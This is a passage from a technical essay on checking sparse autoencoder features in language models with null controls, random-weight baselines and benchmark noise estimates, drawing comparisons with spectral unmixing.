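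A perfect score may be impossible, because a city's country determines its continent and a model could reasonably store the two together. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and treat it as information about the model. They also point out that patching through an SAE replaces the activation with its reconstruction, so any reconstruction error changes the model being tested. The other methods they compared avoid this problem because their transformations are lossless.

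*SAEBench* (2025) adapts the test for SAEs. It uses 7,000 examples to choose the features for each attribute and another 3,000 to score them. It also tried adding the reconstruction error back after each patch, which should have kept the activation closer to the original. But this lowered the Cause score and often reduced the overall score by about 0.02, so *SAEBench* leaves the error out. The scores probably fell because the error still contained some information about the original city. The drop is therefore worth reporting as a rough measure of how much of the attribute the dictionary missed.

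The benchmark uses labels to select features by how well they change one attribute and preserve the others. A good score therefore shows that some group of features can make this edit, not that each feature in the group represents the attribute. Korznikov and colleagues found that dictionaries with partly random weights were about as good for this kind of causal editing as fully trained ones.

### Why influence does not identify a unit

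Steering can succeed with the wrong direction. If the steering direction has a cosine of 0.7 with the true direction, the push moves the activation about as far at right angles to the true direction as along it. At a cosine of 0.1, moving the activation by 1 along the true direction takes a push of 10, almost all of it at right angles. Either push could make the model talk about the concept, but their side effects differ, so researchers should compare directions at equal effect on the target rather than at equal strength.

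Patching can also activate a part of the model that was not in use. Suppose the direction $\mathbf{c}$ has a coefficient of −1 or 1 depending on the concept, but does not affect later layers. Another direction, $\mathbf{r}$, does affect later layers, but its coefficient is always zero on real inputs. If the two are orthogonal, a researcher who tests the direction $(\mathbf{c} + \mathbf{r})/\sqrt{2}$ will find that it tracks the concept. Patching its value from an input where the coefficient of $\mathbf{c}$ is 1 into one where it is −1 adds $\mathbf{c} + \mathbf{r}$ to the activation. This raises the coefficient of $\mathbf{r}$ from 0 to 1 and changes the output, even though the model never used the tested direction to represent the concept.

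Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call this kind of result an interpretability illusion. Most possible interventions put a model into states that no input produces. Huang and colleagues prefer patching because it copies values that the feature has on real inputs, which usually avoids extreme coefficients. But this protection is only partial, since the complete activation in the example is abnormal even though each patched coefficient is normal.

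The ambiguity can also persist in later layers. If they respond to "animal" and "dog" only through a weighted sum, then the effects of any two directions in that plane determine the effects of all the others. All three dictionaries would predict the same output for every possible change, so no experiment on that output could show which pair of directions the model uses. The earlier ablation favoured the true dictionary because the researcher also expected, from the meaning of the words, that a text about a dog should still be about an animal once "dog" is removed.

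A failed intervention is also hard to interpret. Barez and colleagues note that many behaviours depend on redundant pathways, so the model may compensate for losing a feature it normally uses. Identified circuits typically explain only 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour. A small effect may simply mean that a feature is weak or rare, which is a concern for the unstable features whose removal did little harm to GPT-2.

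### Rules to leave out of the fit

SAE researchers could fit their data with and without constraints, as an analyst does in spectral unmixing. The simplest constraint to relax is the rule that coefficients can't be negative. Researchers would keep the dictionary fixed, take the features active on an input and a few that often occur with them, and refit the coefficients by least squares. The group of features would have to be small, because the coefficients would not be unique if all 73,728 were included.

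Suppose that the SAE has learned "animal" correctly but has merged "dog" with it, so that its "dog" feature points along $(\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{d})/\sqrt{2}$. On an input where the true strengths are 0.6 for "animal" and 1 for "dog", the unconstrained coefficients are

$$0.6\,\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{d} = -0.4\,\mathbf{a} + 1.41\,\frac{\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{d}}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The negative amount of "animal" shows that the "dog" feature contains too much of it. With non-negative coefficients, the best fit uses only the "dog" feature and leaves 6% of the squared length unexplained. That error would go unnoticed in an SAE that already leaves 17% unexplained. The test fails if "animal" is never weaker than "dog", because its coefficient then never becomes negative. Errors elsewhere in the dictionary would also produce some negative values, so the researcher would need to compare those for "animal"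 with those for unrelated features. Nobody seems to have used this test to check SAE features.

Researchers can also use an SAE's effect on the model's output as either a training constraint or a test. Most SAEs learn only to reconstruct activations, so if the model still predicts text well when the reconstruction replaces the activation, that is some evidence for the dictionary as a whole. If the SAE was trained to preserve the model's output, the same result shows only that training worked. A developer who trains on one kind of effect should therefore reserve another kind for testing.

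The best test of an individual feature would be to predict an intervention's effect before running it. The prediction should come from editing the text rather than from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the activation moves. For a small enough change, the gradient correctly predicts the effect of any direction, even a random one. To test a "dog" feature, the researcher could replace "dog" with "animal" in a few hundred sentences and record how the model's predictions change. Ablating the feature in the original sentences should cause similar changes, making barking less likely in the model's predictions while keeping them consistent with a text about an animal.

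Barez and colleagues suggest two scores that would suit this comparison: the correlation between predicted and observed effects, and the average size of the error. Both are useful because the effects of a feature that contains half of the right direction could be consistently too small and still correlate perfectly with the prediction. The coefficients should stay within the feature's range on real text, so that a large coefficient cannot make up for a poor direction.

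This test is easiest for concepts that a researcher can remove from a sentence by changing a word. It would be much harder for a feature that supposedly represents awareness of being tested. An edit that makes a test look like ordinary use also changes many other things about the prompt, so the researcher would need several different edits to find out which change the feature consistently responds to.

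## Run controls in which there is nothing to find

Evidence for a feature means little if a random direction would have done nearly as well, even when the feature predicts a label, has a convincing description and changes the model's output when edited. A researcher can check this with a null control, by removing the thing that a score is supposed to detect and repeating the analysis. If the score stays high, it was not evidence of that thing.

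Suppose that an analyst takes the noiseless samples from the earlier examples with materials A and B and shuffles the values in band 2 among them. Each band keeps its values, but the link between the bands disappears. Two components whose amounts sum to one explain all of the variance in the original samples, because those samples lie on a line, but only about half of the variance in the shuffled samples. The good fit to the original samples is therefore evidence for the two-material model. Without the sum-to-one rule, the components (1, 0) and (0, 1) reproduce every sample exactly, shuffled or not, so a perfect fit is not evidence for the model.

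Remote sensing and chemistry have related checks. The Harsanyi–Farrand–Chang test counts only those gaps between eigenvalues that are too large for noise to explain. Chemists who train a model to predict a property sometimes shuffle the property's values among the samples and retrain. Analysts also inspect the residual for leftover structure. It is unclear how often anyone unmixes a scene that contains no mixtures and then scores the endmembers and abundance maps. If this is rare, unmixing researchers could adopt such controls from SAE research, where several groups have run them.

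### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analysed the scans with standard methods. Some points in the salmon's brain appeared to respond to the photographs. The researchers had tested many points without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

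Correcting for the number of tests solves the salmon's problem, but random neural networks are harder to deal with. Even with random weights, a network passes on information about the words in its input, so a probe can often do much better than guessing. The paper therefore recommends comparing a trained network with random ones:

1. Choose a score $T$, such as a probe's accuracy on new texts.
2. Create $B$ networks with the same architecture but without the learned computation, for example by drawing new random weights.
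3. Apply the whole method to each of these networks and record its score $T_b$.
4. Calculate how often a random network does at least as well:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}.$$

If none of 20 random networks reaches the trained network's score, $p$ is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual limit of 0.05.

The paper applies this test to three kinds of probe. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did far better than guessing on every layer of BERT, an early Google language model, but no layer was significantly better than 100 random versions of the model. Probes for parts of speech beat the random versions only in the middle layers. In Pythia-160M, a probe predicted the location of a named place fairly well ($R^2$ of about 0.45) from the word embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. After passing through random layers, the embeddings still gave an $R^2$ of about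 0.38. The trained model's final layers were significantly better than this, so the model does learn some geography beyond its embeddings, but less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

These examples all use probes. The same test on SAEs would require training a new SAE for every random network. Korznikov and colleagues report a training time of 12 hours per SAE on one graphics processor, so training 20 would take ten days.

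Even if an explanation beats a random network, other explanations may also fit. All three dictionaries for "animal" and "dog" would probably pass the test easily. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this lack of identifiability as a deeper problem than false positives, and recommends reporting every explanation that fits.

### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with four altered versions:

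- All weights are random, with the same mean and variance as the trained ones.
- All weights are random except those that turn words into vectors and back.
- The weights are those the model had before its first training step.
- The weights are the trained ones, but every token gets a new random vector each time it occurs.

They then scored written descriptions of 100 features from each SAE. They gave a language model texts with some tokens marked, and it judged from the description whether the marks were in the right places. In the largest model, the scores for the trained network overlapped with those for the networks with random weights. Only the version with random token vectors scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models.

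Strictly speaking, only the version with random token vectors has nothing to find. The other three still represent each word consistently, so a feature that detects a particular word is a correct description of what the network contains. A good description score therefore doesn't show that a feature reflects anything the network learned.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how many different tokens each feature responds to. If a share $p_t$ of a feature's total activation falls on token $t$, the entropy is

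$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t.$$

The entropy is 0 bits for a feature that responds to one token and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. In the trained networks, entropy increased in later layers, as expected if features became more abstract. In the random networks, entropy tended to be lower, and the features did not become more complex with depth. So the SAEs had learned different features from the trained networks than from the random ones, but the description scores did not reflect this.

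Entropy also needs a control. It was consistently high in the version with random token vectors, where there is no reason to expect a feature to favour any particular word. High entropy is therefore a sign of abstraction only if the feature also has a description that predicts its activity.

The contrast between trained and random networks is clearer for chess. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier finding that SAEs extract much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. A random network can't simply pass on a concept like a knight fork from its input, because no single move in a list indicates one.

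### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE instead. They used three baselines:

- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change, while the encoder learns when to activate them.
- The soft-frozen decoder also starts with random directions, but they can move. After each training step, any direction whose cosine with its starting point has fallen below 0.8 is moved back to that limit.
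- The frozen encoder has random encoder weights, so training can adjust only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

The soft-frozen version came from an observation about ordinary training. After 5% of the training steps, most of one SAE's directions had barely moved, but it already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end.

The baselines came close to fully trained SAEs on four measures. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for the accuracy of their written descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing with one feature, 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing on RAVEL, and 0.79 against 0.85 for explained variance. These baseline scores come from more than one baseline. The table gives the results for a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 160 on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B.

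| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No baseline matches the trained SAE on everything. The frozen decoder comes closest on probing but is much worse at causal editing. A method that changes nothing would score about 0.5 on causal editing, so the frozen decoder improves on that score by only a quarter as much as the trained SAE does.

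The causal editing scores are even less informative elsewhere. On a later layer of Gemma, the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.51 and the baselines 0.49 to 0.51. On Llama 3 8B, the trained SAE scored 0.53. The baselines come close in these tests mainly because the trained SAEs score barely higher than making no edit.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether the trained SAEs were significantly better than the controls, using three seeds for each. The trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for one-feature probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. With so few seeds, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the trained SAEs and the controls perform equally well.

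In the first version of the paper's abstract, Korznikov and colleagues concluded that today's SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. In the current version, they conclude only that the usual metrics cannot confirm that they do. The narrower conclusion is better supported, because a good score that a random baseline can also get is poor evidence for an SAE but isn't evidence against it.

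### What a soft-frozen decoder can learn

An obvious objection is that a soft-frozen decoder isn't random by the end of training. A cosine of 0.8 allows each direction to turn by 36.9 degrees, so it can become

$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{u},$$

where $\mathbf{r}$ is the random starting direction and $\mathbf{u}$ is any unit vector at right angles to it. In 2,304 dimensions, $\mathbf{r}$ is almost at right angles to any given true feature, so training can choose $\mathbf{u}$ to point nearly along that feature. The result would have a cosine of about 0.6 with the truth, far above the 0.09 that chance would typically produce.

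Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given true direction has a chance of less than 1 in $10^{315}$ of having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any starting direction. This rules out a close match but not a partial one. As with steering, a partly correct direction can still produce the right edit if the push is large enough and the model hardly responds to the random part of that direction.

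They also tightened the limit, which lets us test this objection. In the table below, the second column follows from the geometry, and the scores are theirs. All the SAEs in this table started from directions drawn uniformly at random. The frozen decoder in the previous table explained more variance (0.570 against 0.430) because its random directions followed the spread of real activations.

| Minimum cosine with the start | Highest cosine with a typical true feature | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Causal editing |
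|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Frozen | Chance | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Causal editing scores fall only slightly until the decoder is completely frozen, then drop sharply. This suggests that the soft-frozen SAE does well because it learns part of each direction, so it is not a true null control. But the result also supports the criticism of the metric, because an SAE whose directions are probably at least 53 degrees from the true ones can score as well on editing as a fully trained SAE.

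Probing behaves differently because it never uses the decoder. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) shuffled the decoder directions among the features of a public SAE, so that nearly every feature had the wrong direction. The scores for probing and descriptions did not change beyond noise, while the RAVEL score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. A frozen decoder is therefore a poor null control for probing, since the encoder can still learn, and a frozen encoder is a better one.

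Nobody appears to have published a direct rebuttal of the frozen baselines. The closest thing is another of Chanin's controls, an SAE with entirely random weights and a threshold chosen to give the same L0 as the trained SAE. The trained SAE beat it on all six benchmarks in the test, including 0.86 against 0.74 for probing with five features and 0.79 against 0.69 for descriptions. But guessing would score 0.5 on probing, so the random SAE achieved about two-thirds of the trained SAE's margin over guessing. The frozen encoder of Korznikov and colleagues also achieved about two-thirds.

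Agreement between runs separates trained SAEs from random ones more clearly. Two frozen decoders with different random directions would share no features at a cosine of 0.7. Even if two soft-frozen decoders both learned as much of the same feature as they could, their directions for it would have a cosine of only about 0.36. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment, the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Random directions cannot explain this agreement, but it doesn't show that the features are correct.

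*Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* builds the null control into its measure of agreement by dividing the similarity between two runs by the similarity expected from random vectors. SAEs trained on Pythia-410M reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random level. In a much smaller network with 128 dimensions, an average cosine of 0.73 was only 2.44 times the random level, because random dictionaries score about 0.30 there. Without this correction, a researcher could overestimate agreement in small networks.

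### How large a difference has to be

A gap between an SAE and its control means little if it is smaller than the benchmark's own noise. Chanin measured this noise for SAEBench, the most widely used set of SAE benchmarks, by running each one five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, the difference between two single runs must exceed

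$$|\Delta|^{*} = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

to be significant at the 5% level. The factor $t_{0.025,4}$, about 2.78, allows for the uncertainty in estimating $s$ from only five runs.

| Benchmark | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest meaningful difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one feature | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Default sparse probing, one feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
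| Default sparse probing, five features | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Descriptions | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Spurious correlation removal, ten features | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

On default probing with one feature, the fully trained SAE scored 0.721 and the frozen decoder scored 0.692. If each score came from a single run, the difference of 0.029 would be below the threshold of 0.035, and a researcher could not conclude that the trained SAE was better. Averaging three runs of each would lower the threshold to about 0.020, and averaging five would lower it to about 0.013. (These values follow from Chanin's formula, although the paper gives smaller ones.) A researcher could instead use sae-probes, which has over 20 times as many datasets and can detect a difference of 0.004 from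 single runs.

Even 0.035 is too low for comparing two ways of training an SAE, because it covers only the noise from retesting one fixed SAE. Across Korznikov and colleagues' three seeds, the trained SAE's score had a standard deviation of 0.026, almost three times the benchmark noise. The gap of 0.029 was not significant in their test. The close match on probing may therefore be partly due to the benchmark's imprecision. Running the frozen baselines on sae-probes would be a better test.

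### Scores that fail against known answers

A benchmark can give consistent results and still measure the wrong thing. Chanin therefore trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known, and checked whether SAEs with more accurate directions got better scores. Sparse probing did reasonably well. For features common enough to fit in the dictionary, its scores had a rank correlation with true accuracy of between 0.48 and 0.87, depending on the task and the number of features in the probe.

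Two other benchmarks failed. One, targeted probe perturbation, switches off the features that matter most to a classifier for one profession, then compares the damage to that classifier with the damage to classifiers for other professions. With ten features switched off, its correlation with the truth was −0.03. Chanin also ran a null control using true features too rare to expect the SAE to learn them. A good benchmark would have shown no correlation in this control, but the correlation rose to 0.42.

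Spurious correlation removal starts with a biased classifier, for example one trained on data in which every doctor is a man. It measures how much of the bias disappears when the researcher switches off the features most associated with gender. With ten features switched off, the correlation between an SAE's score and how closely it matched the truth was 0.65. With 500, it was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse. The counterpart of a null control is a positive control, in which the thing sought is certainly present. Chanin ran one using a perfect dictionary, with exactly the right directions and activations. Even with ten features switched off, it scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

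On Gemma-2-2B, scores on the same two benchmarks fell as training continued with 500 features switched off, which would imply that less training is better. The spurious correlation removal score also fell with ten features switched off for both BatchTopK SAEs. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both benchmarks, and the evidence supports this.

The remaining benchmarks separate similar SAEs poorly. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, with three random seeds each, and calculated how much of the variation in each score came from the choice of variant. Chanin then repeated the calculation on 5,000 sets of pure noise to see what share would arise by chance. The share exceeded 20% in fewer than one in a thousand sets.

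Only seven of 34 metrics cleared that bar on the real SAEs. Four were basic measures of reconstruction and of how many features are ever active. The others were two versions of sae-probes and the overall RAVEL score. For default probing with one feature, the choice of variant accounted for 5% of the variation and the random seed for 71%, and a different variant scored highest with each of the three seeds. Some of the variants may be equally good, in which case a benchmark should not separate them, but a developer who trained each variant once would still see one score highest.

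### Matching the control to the claim

Each control removes something different, so the right one depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

| Claim | Control | Result that would weaken the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The network learned this feature | Random layers with the trained embeddings | An SAE trained on it has a feature that is active on the same texts |
| The feature is active on the right inputs | A random encoder with the same L0 | One of its features detects the concept as well |
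| The direction is right | Directions frozen at random or shuffled among features | Edits work as well |
| The benchmark measures quality | Features that the SAE cannot contain, and a perfect dictionary | High scores for the former or low scores for the latter |

The control must also repeat any search the researcher carried out. Someone who chose the best of 73,728 features for a concept should compare it with the best of 73,728 random features, not with an average one. Otherwise, the comparison doesn't correct for the number of features searched, which is the error the salmon study demonstrated.

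Unmixing researchers could easily adapt the frozen-decoder control by replacing the endmembers with library spectra of materials known to be absent from the scene, fitting only the abundances, and comparing the reconstruction error with that of the original endmembers. Mineral spectra are so similar that the wrong minerals might also fit many pixels well. If they did, the fit of the original endmembers would be poor evidence that those minerals were present.
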